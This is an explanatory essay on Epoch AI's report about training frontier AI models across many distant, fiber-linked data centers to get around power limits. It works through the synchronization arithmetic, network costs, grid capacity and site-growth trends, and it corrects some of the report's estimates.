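# Epoch AI's report on decentralized training as an answer to power limits

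## What the report asks and the background it needs

Companies train their largest AI models on clusters of specialized chips, and a single cluster can now use as much electricity as a city. By mid-2025 the largest training runs drew more than 100 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest run in 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The computing used to train a leading model grows four- to fivefold a year. Better chips offset some of this growth, since leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, and longer runs offset a little more by spreading the work over time. Power demand still grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year.

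No single site comes near the upper part of that range. In November 2026 the largest AI data center in operation was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, with about 1.04 GW for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.26 GW in 2028. Cooling and other overhead add perhaps a fifth to these figures. For comparison, the Grand Coulee Dam, the largest power plant in the United States, has a capacity of 6.8 GW.

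Utilities have been wary of much smaller requests. In June 2024 John Ketchum, chief executive of the utility company NextEra Energy, told Bloomberg News that technology companies had asked him for sites that could take 5 GW. "That's the size of powering the city of Miami," he said in the interview, which also appeared in EnergyNow as *Tech Firms Ask NextEra for Enough Electricity to Power Entire Cities* (2024). The interviewer paraphrased him as saying that some places in the country could fit 1 GW, but finding a site for 5 GW would take some work. In December 2025 NextEra announced plans to develop several campuses with Google at the smaller, gigawatt scale, according to Nuclear News' *NextEra expands data center plans* (2025).

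In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published on 28 October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI proposed a way around the mismatch. They start from Ketchum's remark and extend it to 10 GW, a figure Ketchum did not discuss. A developer could build smaller data centers wherever a few hundred megawatts are available, join them with its own fiber-optic cable, and run them as one cluster, so it would not need to find 10 GW in one place.

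To show that decentralized training could work, Sevilla and Troynikov designed a run across 23 sites beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fiber. Over about 100 days, the cluster would carry out 5 × 10^28 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, the usual unit of training compute), about a hundred times the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run they knew of. They conclude that the design is technically feasible, that it would lengthen training by at most 5%, and that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. They flatly reject the conventional wisdom that a large run needs its chips in one place. They still consider securing power a major challenge, but one that is "unlikely to significantly slow AI scaling".

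### How a training run works

A language model is a function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions slightly. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, divides this cycle into three steps. In the forward pass, the model processes text and produces predictions. In the backward pass, the software computes the gradient, a list with one number per parameter for the direction and strength of its adjustment. In the last step, the software uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters.

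A single token is a poor guide to how the model's weights should change, so each update uses a batch of many tokens. If the batch is too small, the gradient is noisy, but a very large batch wastes text because the extra tokens hardly change the gradient. The *Playbook* gives the usual size as 4 to 60 million tokens. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, or roughly 235,000 updates.

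Each of those updates starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so a developer cannot have one data center run the first half of training while another runs the second half. Instead, the machines have to split the work within each update and exchange results before the next one begins.

They need to share it because a single chip has too little memory and would take too long. Training requires storing the parameters, the gradient and some running statistics, which take up about 16 bytes per parameter in total by the *Playbook*'s count. A model with 405 billion parameters therefore needs about 6,480 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2024, holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 81 of them to store the model before any text has gone through it. Meta trained its model of that size, Llama 3.1 405B, on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. One chip with enough memory, working at the same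 rate, would have needed over 3,000 years.

### Dividing the work between sites

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide training among sites. Every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, and the sites then combine their gradients.

Suppose a developer has two sites, A and B, and A has twice as many chips. To keep the arithmetic visible, let the model have a single parameter, which now stands at 2.00 at both sites. The next batch contains 6 million tokens. A takes 4 million and B takes 2 million, so that they finish at about the same time. Over its tokens A finds an average gradient of 0.50, and B finds 0.20. They exchange these results and weight them by the number of tokens:

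(4 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.20) / 6 = 0.40

With a step size of 0.1, each site moves its parameter to 2.00 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 1.96. A single site with all 6 million tokens would also have reached 1.96. Without the exchange, A would have moved to 1.95 and B to 1.98, and the two copies would have drifted further apart with every batch.

A real model has trillions of such numbers instead of one, but the procedure is the same. The exchange is called synchronization, and the operation that gives every site the combined gradient is called an all-reduce. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as a single cluster would have produced, so splitting a run this way takes more time and money but doesn't affect the model's quality.

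Two further properties matter when sites are far apart. First, the amount of data in each exchange depends on the number of parameters, not the number of tokens, so a larger batch allows more computing between exchanges without making them larger. The limit is the critical batch size, beyond which extra tokens bring sharply diminishing returns. Second, sites can send some of the data while they are still computing. The backward pass runs from the model's last layer to its first, so the last layer's gradient can be sent while the chips work on earlier layers.

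Sevilla and Troynikov use other ways of splitting a model only within each site. Tensor parallelism, for example, divides individual matrix multiplications among chips, which must swap intermediate results before the calculation can continue. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of a 2025 online textbook by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, works through a simplified example in which the chips do this four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. With 100 layers, the chips would stop and wait 400 times in one forward and backward pass. These waits are tolerable between neighboring racks but would make training impractically slow between states.

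Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers and passes the data from group to group. Distance is less obviously a problem for this method. Austin and colleagues point out that it moves little data and so tolerates slow links, but that groups sit idle while they wait for work. Epoch AI chose data parallelism between sites mostly because it is conceptually the simplest method. The choice also matches ordinary practice at Google as Austin and colleagues describe it, where engineers split the model within a tightly linked "pod" of up to 8,960 chips and use pure data parallelism between pods.

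Data parallelism requires every site to have room for the whole model. The smallest site in the report's design, at about 300 megawatts, would hold about 110,000 chips, so it would meet this requirement easily. The requirement would be an obstacle for someone with a single gaming computer, a case that people also call "decentralized".

### Three things called decentralized

The mildest form of decentralized training spreads a run over several buildings on the same campus or close together. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, using data parallelism between them. This overcomes the limit on what one building can hold but does little to ease the limit on power, because the buildings generally depend on the same local grid.

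The report is about large data centers hundreds of kilometers apart, in different grid regions. One developer controls them all, connects them with fiber reserved for training, and can plan the chips, fiber and timetable together.

Internet training pools many small machines, often with different owners, over ordinary connections. Sevilla covered it separately two months after the report, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), noting that it is what most people picture when they hear of decentralized training. Over a typical home connection, plain data parallelism would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek v3, so these projects use low-communication training, in which each machine either makes many updates alone before synchronizing or sends a compressed gradient. Unlike plain data parallelism, these methods don't exactly reproduce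 the result of training on a single cluster, and the model can be somewhat worse. The report's design doesn't depend on them.

The terms "distributed" and "decentralized" training don't have settled meanings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, observes that writers use them interchangeably and argues for keeping them apart because the motives and policy problems differ. It discusses the difficulty of powering frontier clusters under "distributed" training. Epoch's own earlier work also used "geographically distributed" where the report uses "decentralized".

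### Where the question came from, and the argument

Epoch AI's earlier report, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024, "the 2024 report" from here on), examined four things that might stop training compute from growing about fourfold a year: electric power, chip manufacturing, the supply of training data, and the delays that build up because a model must make its updates one after another. Training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP looked feasible by 2030, and Epoch AI thought power was likely to limit training first, followed by chips.

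The 2024 report had already outlined the remedy. It estimated 1 to 5 GW for a single campus by 2030 and 2 to 45 GW for a network of sites across the United States, and judged that neither the length nor the capacity of the cables would be the main obstacle. But it did not list the sites, map the cable route or itemize the price. Sevilla and Troynikov do all three for one training run. As a stress test, they assume the run is pure pretraining. In practice, they expect much of the computing to go into generating synthetic data and into reinforcement learning, where a model practices on tasks and learns from its scores. Both are easier to spread over many sites.

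Their case is partly engineering and partly a prediction about how companies will behave. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. The power exists in pieces, though not in one place. Few sites could take a new load of 5 or 10 GW, but many existing plants stand idle for much of the year, and the grid around them could support data centers of a few hundred megawatts each.
2. Distant sites can synchronize fast enough. With dedicated fiber, the exchange of gradients takes so little time compared with the processing of a batch that training slows by 5% at worst.
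3. The network is cheap beside the data centers. Thousands of kilometers of cable and the equipment to use it cost a small fraction of what the developer must spend on buildings and chips anyway.
4. Companies will split their runs when they cannot get a large enough site. They would rather have one big campus, which is simpler to run, but they will accept the extra engineering if the alternative is a smaller cluster.

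Therefore, the shortage of multi-gigawatt sites is unlikely to slow the growth of AI training by much.

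## Can distant data centers stay synchronized, and at what cost?

The sites in the report's design have to combine their gradients once per update, so the slowdown depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges and how long each exchange takes. Sevilla and Troynikov limit the slowdown to 5% in the worst case, in which every chip is idle throughout the exchange.

### The time between exchanges

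The calculation starts from power. The design uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that draws 132 kilowatts. Other computing equipment adds 10%, and cooling and power losses multiply the result by 1.35, for a total of 196 kilowatts per rack. Ten gigawatts can therefore run about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million chips, with a combined peak of 1.84 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, 100 days (8.64 million seconds) of training yields

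1.84 × 10^22 × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP,

which Sevilla and Troynikov round to 5 × 10^28.

They use it to train a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model: 4 trillion of its 72 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the budget covers 2,000 trillion tokens (6 × 4 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^15 = 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP). That is 500 tokens per active parameter, far above the roughly 20 that would minimize training compute, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterward. The mixture of experts increases the traffic between sites, which must exchange a gradient for all 72 trillion parameters. A dense model with 4 trillion parameters would need the same arithmetic but send one-eighteenth of the data.

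The batch size comes from Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, who trained about 400 small language models at the chip company Cerebras and fitted a formula for the critical batch size:

critical batch = 0.0471 × D^0.462

D is the number of training tokens, and the result is in sequences of 2,048 tokens. For 2,000 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 552,000 sequences, or 1.1 billion tokens. The run has about 1.8 million updates, so to finish in 100 days the cluster must complete each one in about 4.8 seconds, 5% of which is 240 milliseconds.

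### Sending the gradient around the ring

If every site sent its gradient directly to the other 22, traffic would grow with each site added. A ring all-reduce avoids this. With five sites in a loop, A to E, the gradient is split into five slices, and each site collects one. For C's slice, A sends its numbers to B, which adds its own and passes the sum to C. Meanwhile, E sends its numbers to D, which does the same from the other side. C adds both sums to its own numbers and sends the total back through B to A and through D to E. The other four slices move in the same way at the same time, so every link is busy in both directions.

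Each link carries four-fifths of the gradient in each direction. With 23 sites the fraction is 22/23, so a link carries the gradient roughly once each way however many sites join. The partial sums travel halfway around the loop and the totals travel halfway back, so distance adds the delay of one full trip around the loop.

At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient of the 72-trillion-parameter model is 1.15 petabits. A 6 Pbps link sends it in about 190 milliseconds. Light in glass fiber travels 200 km per millisecond, so the 4,800 km loop adds 24 milliseconds. Switches add less than 1 millisecond, and resending damaged data adds about 1 more. The exchange takes roughly 216 milliseconds in total, or 4.5% of the time per update.

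Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, but the racks could supply that bandwidth. Even the smallest site would have 1,530 racks with a combined Ethernet capacity of 44 Pbps, and its two links would use 12 Pbps of that.

Epoch AI's 2024 report reached similar conclusions with a rougher design. It assumed an 11,000 km loop connecting major data centers across the country. A signal would take 55 milliseconds to travel the loop, and the report's simpler all-reduce needed two trips, or 110 milliseconds. The report projected bandwidth of 4 to 20 Pbps between neighboring sites by 2030, assuming faster switches. The newer design achieves bandwidth near the bottom of that range using switches already on sale, about 118 at each end of a link.

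The 2024 report also assumed batches of only 60 million tokens, but still found that latency would not be the main constraint. This was because it allowed up to 300 days of training and estimated the largest possible run, without requiring that the chips stay busy. With batches of that size, the newer report's 2,000 trillion tokens would take 33 million updates. At 110 milliseconds each, signal delays alone would add up to 42 days, which is tolerable in a 300-day run but far too long for a 100-day one.

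### What the network costs

Sevilla and Troynikov estimate that the fiber would cost about $290 million. Most of this is for digging, which costs $53,000 per km; the roughly 120 fiber pairs needed for 6 Pbps add only $6,700 per km. Switches cost another $120 million, at 236 per site and about $21,600 each. The total of $410 million is less than half a percent of the $90 billion they estimate for constructing the data centers, which excludes another $150 billion for racks.

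Epoch AI's list of assumptions omits optical transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Each fiber channel carries 800 gigabits per second, so a 6 Pbps link needs 7,500 channels, with a transceiver at both ends of each, and 23 links need 345,000 transceivers. The claim that the network adds less than 1% to construction costs holds only if transceivers cost less than about $1,400 each, which seems unlikely for equipment that sends 800 gigabits per second over long distances. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion, more than eight times the cost of everything else on the list combined.

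The estimate for amplifiers also looks too low. Long fibers need amplifiers along the route to boost the signal, and Sevilla and Troynikov estimate that these cost $500 to $1,000 per km, or at most $4.8 million for the network. They seem to have counted each kilometer of route once, although the cable holds about 120 fiber pairs and each pair needs its own amplification. If the price applies per pair, the amplifiers cost between $290 million and $580 million.

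With both corrections, the network would cost about $4.4 billion, or 5% of the construction cost, so the report's "less than 1%" is probably wrong. That is still under 2% of what the developer would spend on buildings and racks together. Transceivers would have to cost about $32,000 each for the network to reach 5% of that total.

Some network engineers disagree. *GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centers "impractical" because they are expensive and use bandwidth inefficiently. The paper gives no cost estimate, and the work it cites for the claim is about scheduling jobs within clusters. The complaint about inefficiency is fair, since the links in Epoch's report would carry gradients for about 190 milliseconds in every 5 seconds and be idle 96% of the time. An operator who sells network capacity could hardly accept this, but a developer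 with $150 billion of racks waiting on the link would, because idle chips cost far more than idle fiber.

The assumption of scarce bandwidth also explains why Dai and colleagues split the model by layers instead of using data parallelism. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in a simulation of Llama 3 405B training at two sites. Bandwidth affected the results much more than latency, which made little difference between 4 and 128 milliseconds. Over a link of 4 gigabytes per second, splitting by layers was up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism. Above 1,024 gigabytes per second (about 8 Tbps), the gap became negligible. A link of that speed would take about 0.8 seconds to send the gradient of the 405-billion-parameter model, while the report's links would send a gradient 178 times larger in a quarter of that time. If a developer can buy that much bandwidth,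 data parallelism is a reasonable choice.

### If the batches have to be smaller

The 1.1-billion-token batch is the least reliable number in the calculation. It is 18 times the largest batch used for DeepSeek v3. Bergsma and colleagues trained models of at most 3.3 billion parameters on at most 549 billion tokens, so Epoch AI extrapolates their formula to 3,600 times as much data.

Other evidence still supports the formula. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2024), using different data and training settings, found an exponent of 0.47, close to the 0.462 that Bergsma and colleagues found. Converted to the same definition, their formula would allow a batch of 1.8 billion tokens. For BERT, a language model from 2018, the formula of Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch of about 12 million tokens. This fits an older result in which researchers trying to speed up BERT's training gained nothing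 by raising the batch to 16.8 million. DeepSeek v3 is also consistent with the formula, which gives about 117 million tokens for its much smaller dataset. DeepSeek used roughly half of that.

An error of 0.05 in the exponent would change the extrapolated batch by a factor of 1.5. The larger risk is that the relation changes beyond the tested range, and there is no public evidence on whether it does.

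The table shows the effect of smaller batches, keeping the 2,000 trillion tokens and the 100 days fixed. The middle row uses Zhang and colleagues' formula and their own, stricter definition of the critical batch, which allows large batches to use at most 20% more tokens.

| Tokens per batch | Time per update | 5% limit | Slowdown at 6 Pbps, with no overlap | Bandwidth that would meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
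| 1.1 billion | 4.8 s | 240 ms | 4.5% | 5.3 Pbps |
| 360 million | 1.5 s | 77 ms | 14% | 22 Pbps |
| 63 million (DeepSeek v3) | 0.27 s | 14 ms | 79% | none |

In the middle case, a developer could solve the problem by adding fiber, though 22 Pbps on each of two links would use all 44 Pbps of Ethernet capacity at the smallest site. With DeepSeek's batch, neither more fiber nor faster fiber would help, because a signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and light in a vacuum would still take 16. So without overlap, the design can tolerate a batch about a third of the extrapolated size, but not one much smaller.

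The 5% figure also leaves out a cost of the large batch itself. Bergsma and colleagues relate the tokens a model needs to reach a given quality to the batch size B:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B / critical batch)

Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of tokens, so half of the 2,000 trillion tokens are used only to finish sooner. The D in the formula for the critical batch size stands for the minimum, so strictly it should be 1,000 trillion. That lowers the critical batch size to about 820 million tokens, and the slowdown at 6 Pbps is then 6%, just over the limit.

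Most of this penalty would apply to a single campus too. If 3.7 million chips shared a batch of 63 million tokens, each would have 17 to process. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* modeled single clusters of chips available in 2024 and found that three-month runs stop being efficient at around 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because moving data within and between chips then takes longer than the arithmetic. If batches grow as Zhang and colleagues found, the limit rises to about 3 × 10^30. The report's run lies between these limits, so a developer who could not use very large batches would struggle to train this model in 100 days even on one campus. A campus could still use somewhat smaller batches than 23 distant sites, and so need somewhat fewer tokens, which means the penalty for decentralization is probably a little larger than the slowdown alone suggests.

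The developer can also overlap much of the exchange with the backward pass, which takes about two-thirds of the computing time. With DeepSeek's batch size, the backward pass would last about 180 milliseconds, long enough for 12 Pbps links to send nearly the whole gradient. The first layer's gradient would still be ready only at the end of the pass and would then take 24 milliseconds to circle the loop, so the slowdown would be about 9% instead of 79%. This is a best case, because a site that processes its share of the batch in several portions has the complete gradient only during the last portion, which leaves less time to send it.

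If neither large batches nor overlap were enough, the developer could fall back on low-communication training and accept some risk to the model's quality.

### What developers have tested

The closest public precedent for the report's method is a test by Nvidia in May 2025. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia used a similar form of data parallelism to train a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Neighboring sites in the report's loop are only about 200 km apart on average, but the report's model is over 200 times larger and its loop has 23 sites. Nvidia has since tried to make such training routine. Lockwood's *multicluster training* notes that the company proposed adding communication between data centers to NCCL, the software library its chips use to exchange data.

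Links have so far been much slower than the report's 6 Pbps. Dai and colleagues connected 64 Huawei chips at three sites with 3.2 Tbps over 120 km, about 1/1,900 of that bandwidth. They scheduled the layers better, which cut the time per update by about 9%. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an announcement by WEKA, a storage company involved in the project, describes a commercial link by the data center operator WhiteFiber that carries 136 Tbps over 83 km. The report's links would need 44 times that bandwidth.

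None of this tests how breakdowns would affect a network of 23 sites. A single cut cable might do little damage. It would turn the loop into a line, but each link would still have to carry the gradient only about once each way, so the exchange could in principle take about as long as before. A second cut would split the network in two.

Failing chips are the worse problem. If each chip failed once a year, a cluster of 3.7 million would have a failure every 9 seconds, and in ordinary synchronized training one failure can hold up the whole cluster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed at Google to contain these failures. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. The model is cut into 24 fragments. At each step the learners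 send their versions of one fragment to a central program, which merges them and sends the result back. The merge gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens. If a learner breaks down, the program merges the versions from the rest.

Douillard and colleagues simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, at one failure per chip per year. With ordinary data parallelism and software that could drop and restore failed groups of chips, the cluster spent 58% of its time on useful work. Splitting the chips among eight learners raised this to 88%. As a rule of thumb, they say that a cluster with many learners spends the same share of its time on useful work as one learner's chips would alone. By that rule, the report's 23 sites, with about 160,000 chips each, would also reach roughly 88%, while one fully synchronized cluster of the same total size would fall below 40%. The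 failure rate is deliberately harsh, but the comparison favors splitting the run, whereas the report counts splitting as a disadvantage for reliability.

Model quality was similar to that of ordinary data parallelism. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with eight learners under the simulated failures averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 69.7 with data parallelism, and 58.6 on image benchmarks, against 59.4. Results also matched for the largest model tested, which had 9 billion parameters. The report's model would be 8,000 times larger than that. The millions of chips were only simulated, and the physical experiments used on the order of a thousand.

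The method also needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth. For the report's design, that would be about 60 Tbps per link, less than half of what WhiteFiber's link carries.

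## Is the power there, and would companies split their sites?

To find power for the design, Sevilla and Troynikov looked for plants that are idle for much of the year. They started from the federal list of generators for 2024, kept the gas plants rated above 300 megawatts, and used data from the Environmental Protection Agency to see how much electricity each plant had produced. They counted the rest as spare:

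spare capacity = rated output − average output over the year

The report's largest example is the Rock Springs plant in Maryland, which runs only when local demand peaks and produces 2% of what it could. That implies a rated output of about 795 megawatts and an average output of 16, which leaves 779 megawatts unused on average.

The 23 plants in Epoch AI's table each have between 307 and 779 megawatts to spare, for a total of 10.03 GW. Losing any one of them would bring the total below 10 GW. Judging by their coordinates, LG&E Monroe and MPC Generating in Georgia are about 300 meters apart, and Red Oak and Sayreville in New Jersey are about a kilometer apart. Epoch AI's database uses a rule of thumb that treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center. By that rule, the design has 21 sites, and the two combined sites need roughly 850 and 900 megawatts.

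### Idle on average, busy at the peak

Two percent of a year is about 175 hours at full output, and for Rock Springs those are the hours when the local grid most needs the plant. If a data center next door draws 779 megawatts at the same time, something else has to supply the plant's existing customers. So the plant can spare 779 megawatts for most of the year, but perhaps nothing during those hours.

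The formula is more misleading for plants that run often. Suppose one plant is rated at 408 megawatts and runs for 2% of the year, while another is rated at 800 megawatts and runs at full output for twelve hours a day. The formula gives both 400 megawatts of spare capacity. But without power from other plants, a data center beside the first would have to shut down for about a week a year, and one beside the second for twelve hours a day. Epoch AI's table lists only the spare capacity, so it doesn't show this difference.

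Most of the sites would probably face peak demand at the same time, which limits the benefit of spreading them out. Based on their locations, 16 of the 23 plants, with 7.1 of the 10 GW, appear to be in the territory of PJM, which operates the grid from New Jersey to northern Illinois. A single heat wave can cover much of that area, and PJM would then want all 16 plants at once. Splitting a data center eases the strain on local power lines, but the region still has to generate the same total power.

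The plan also depends on having enough fuel. Ten gigawatts running all year would use 88 terawatt-hours, half of what all US data centers used in 2023. If Rock Springs supplied the neighboring data center around the clock, it would burn about 50 times as much gas as it does now. A plant meant to cover peaks in demand may not have a pipeline or a gas contract for that, especially in winter, when homes need gas for heating. Its air-quality permit may also limit how many hours it can run. In practice, the data center would draw on the whole grid, and more efficient plants would generate much of the extra power, but the list of 23 plants is no evidence that those more efficient plants could do so.

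Sevilla and Troynikov concede that these particular plants probably could not lend so much capacity, but they treat the plants as a sign that companies could find similar amounts nearby. This is a weak sign, because average use can be low even when there is very little spare capacity at peak demand.

### Cutting back for a few hours

A better argument for the premise relies on data centers using less power when demand peaks. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Norris and colleagues, who estimated that the existing US grid could take on 76 GW of new data centers if they agreed to throttle their chips for about 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time. Even if all 22 hours fell within a 100-day training run and the whole cluster stopped for each of them, the run would finish less than a day late.

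Seventy-six gigawatts is enough for seven clusters of the report's size, but one developer could not expect to get all of it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from November 2025, estimates that AI data centers in the United States will need 20 to 30 GW in total by late 2027. The 76 GW is also a national total, and a given site may lack adequate power lines. Utilities may also ask for more than 22 hours of cuts. The same overview describes deals in which data centers cut their use sharply for 1% to 5% of the year. At 5%, a 100-day run would lose about five days if the cuts were evenly spread, which is as much as Sevilla and Troynikov allow for synchronization. Diesel generators could cover only some of these hours, because at gigawatt scale they might reach a federal pollution threshold within a few hours of running.

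Cutbacks at one site could also hold up all the others, since every site has to finish its share of the batch before the next update. Rock Springs would have about 7.8% of the cluster's power. If it lost half of that and kept its usual share of the tokens, each batch would take 9.6 seconds instead of 4.8, and the 10 GW cluster would run at half speed. Redividing the tokens in proportion to each site's remaining power would cut the batch time to 5.0 seconds. Sevilla and Troynikov mention this flexibility in a footnote, where they also admit that leaving such expensive chips idle at peak times limits the strategy's appeal.

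*PowerScale* (Mehboob and Zink, 2026) turns this idea into a system for sites whose available power keeps changing. It groups sites into regional clusters by distance and available power. Sites in a cluster synchronize often. Each cluster sends its results to a central program whenever it is ready, and the program gives less weight to outdated results. When a site's power changes substantially, the system regroups the sites. In a simulation of 100 sites, the system used up to 3.9 times less energy than having every site report directly to the center, and it took no longer to reach the same accuracy.

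The energy saving would mostly disappear in the report's design. It comes largely from avoiding long waits on slow links, during which chips still draw 25% to 35% of their peak power, and the report's chips would wait only about 4% of the time. The main experiment also trained a small image classifier on 60,000 pictures. The report's design could still use the regrouping and avoid waiting for the slowest region, but it would no longer reproduce ordinary training exactly. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo offers much the same freedom from waiting and has had larger tests.

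I think premise 1 holds in a weaker form. The grid probably has room for 10 GW split across several sites if the developer accepts power interruptions, but the 23 plants don't show that it has room for 10 GW of constant load.

### One campus or many

Utilities also have reasons to prefer smaller data centers. A very large customer requires new lines and substations, and if demand for AI falls or a young company such as OpenAI goes bankrupt, the utility is left with equipment that few others can use. Epoch AI argues that a utility could more easily replace a smaller customer. This seems right, although if a developer with several sites went bankrupt, all the utilities supplying them would lose money at once, with a smaller loss for each.

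The argument about grid connection queues is less convincing. According to Epoch AI, requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. All 23 sites are above 200 megawatts, so a developer who applied for all of them when the report came out would wait until about May 2030. Staying under the threshold would take more than 50 sites. Splitting helps more if the developer generates its own power while it waits. Meta and xAI have started sites with hundreds of megawatts of off-grid generation, the same scale as the report's sites. Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation.

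Transmission sets a firmer limit. The highest-capacity power corridors in the United States carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW campus that relied on distant plants would need more than one. One corridor could supply a campus of 2 or 3 GW, so transmission limits are a reason to split only the very largest clusters.

Smaller sites are also safer for the grid in one respect, because a fault at one of them would remove a few hundred megawatts of load instead of 10 GW. But synchronized chips work and pause together wherever they are. Lockwood quotes an OpenAI paper on power stabilization that describes synchronized jobs filling most of a data center, or even several data centers on the same grid. If the report's sites all stopped computing during each exchange, their combined demand could fall by several gigawatts for a fifth of a second, every five seconds. The developer would have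 to smooth out these drops by overlapping the exchange with computation or by keeping the chips artificially busy.

However, a network has more links that can fail, needs more complicated software, and requires permits and skilled workers in many places. The fiber alone would cross many states. Sevilla and Troynikov also point out that a campus is safer if training methods change, because any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but the reverse is not true. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning currently favor networks, but a new technique that needs heavy communication could make a campus the better choice after the developer has built 23 sites.

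Some developers are planning for a single site. Crusoe, a data center company, says it designed its 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming to grow to 10 GW. If the campus reaches that size, the report's cluster would fit on one site.

Sevilla and Troynikov are unclear about when they expect companies to split training across sites. In their subtitle, they expect developers to reach "multi-gigawatt levels before adopting decentralized training". Near the end, they expect single sites of up to 1 GW, and networks of sites, each up to a few gigawatts, for clusters above 10 GW. This second forecast omits clusters between 1 and 10 GW, which is a large gap because about half of the 4 to 16 GW range forecast for the biggest run in 2030 is below 10 GW.

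### How fast single sites are growing

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for power at a single AI data center had doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. The estimate is based on only six records, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 8 to 13 months. The record for computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more with each watt, and Epoch AI found in June that it was doubling every seven months. New Carlisle holds the record for power, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest by computing capacity in November 2026.

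The report's 10 GW includes cooling and power losses, so the comparable figure for computing equipment is 7.4 GW. If the trend continues from New Carlisle's 1.04 GW, a single campus would reach 7.4 GW after 2.8 doublings, in early 2029. The sites now under construction suggest a later date. Expansions at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 roughly keep up with the trend into early 2027, but the three record sites that Epoch AI projects for 2028 have about half the power the trend predicts. A line fitted to the projected sites gives a doubling time of 20 months. Growth at that pace from Fairwater's 2.26 GW in May 2028 would reach 7.4 GW in 2031. Epoch AI cautions that five projections are weak evidence of a slowdown. Still, a developer who wants a 10 GW cluster before 2029 probably can't count on having it on one campus.

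More efficient chips would lower the power requirement, though. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak speed. The report's cluster would have about 9.3 million. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana should have 3.7 million at the start of 2028, with about 1.7 GW of computing equipment. At that efficiency, the report's training run would need only 4.2 GW, which two campuses the size of Fairwater could supply. Sevilla and Troynikov expected better hardware by the time anyone built such a cluster, but used current chips to keep the design concrete. With better chips, a company that didn't build one enormous campus would be much more likely to link two or three very large ones than 23 small ones.

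Companies may not need to split training runs for now. In its November 2025 overview, Epoch AI judged that they probably would not have to for the next two years. It expected the largest run to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by then, and Fairwater to have twice as many. The largest site included in the June 2026 projections for the end of 2027 is QTS Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million. That is still enough if the owner gives most of the site to one run. The longer trend also favors training on a single campus. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed for frontier training was doubling every year as of 2025, slightly more slowly than the power of the largest site.

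### Training across sites so far

Companies have begun to link sites. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that Google trained Gemini across several sites, with several clusters at each. According to Lockwood, Google used data parallelism between groups of 4,096 chips, as the report's design does between sites. OpenAI has confirmed that it used multiple clusters for GPT-4.5. These cases show that the software works, but they are much weaker evidence about training over long distances, because separate clusters can be in the same city.

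Microsoft has gone furthest toward the report's design. In October 2025 it opened a Fairwater data center in Atlanta and connected it to the one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away (Priyadarshini, 2025, *Microsoft Unveils Its Most Ambitious AI Infrastructure Yet*). TechInformed reported that Microsoft had added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year and that OpenAI used the network. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs described "a network of sites supporting that one job". By Epoch AI's estimates, the two sites together should have had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, so they may already have matched the world's largest single campus, Colossus 2, at 1.1 million.

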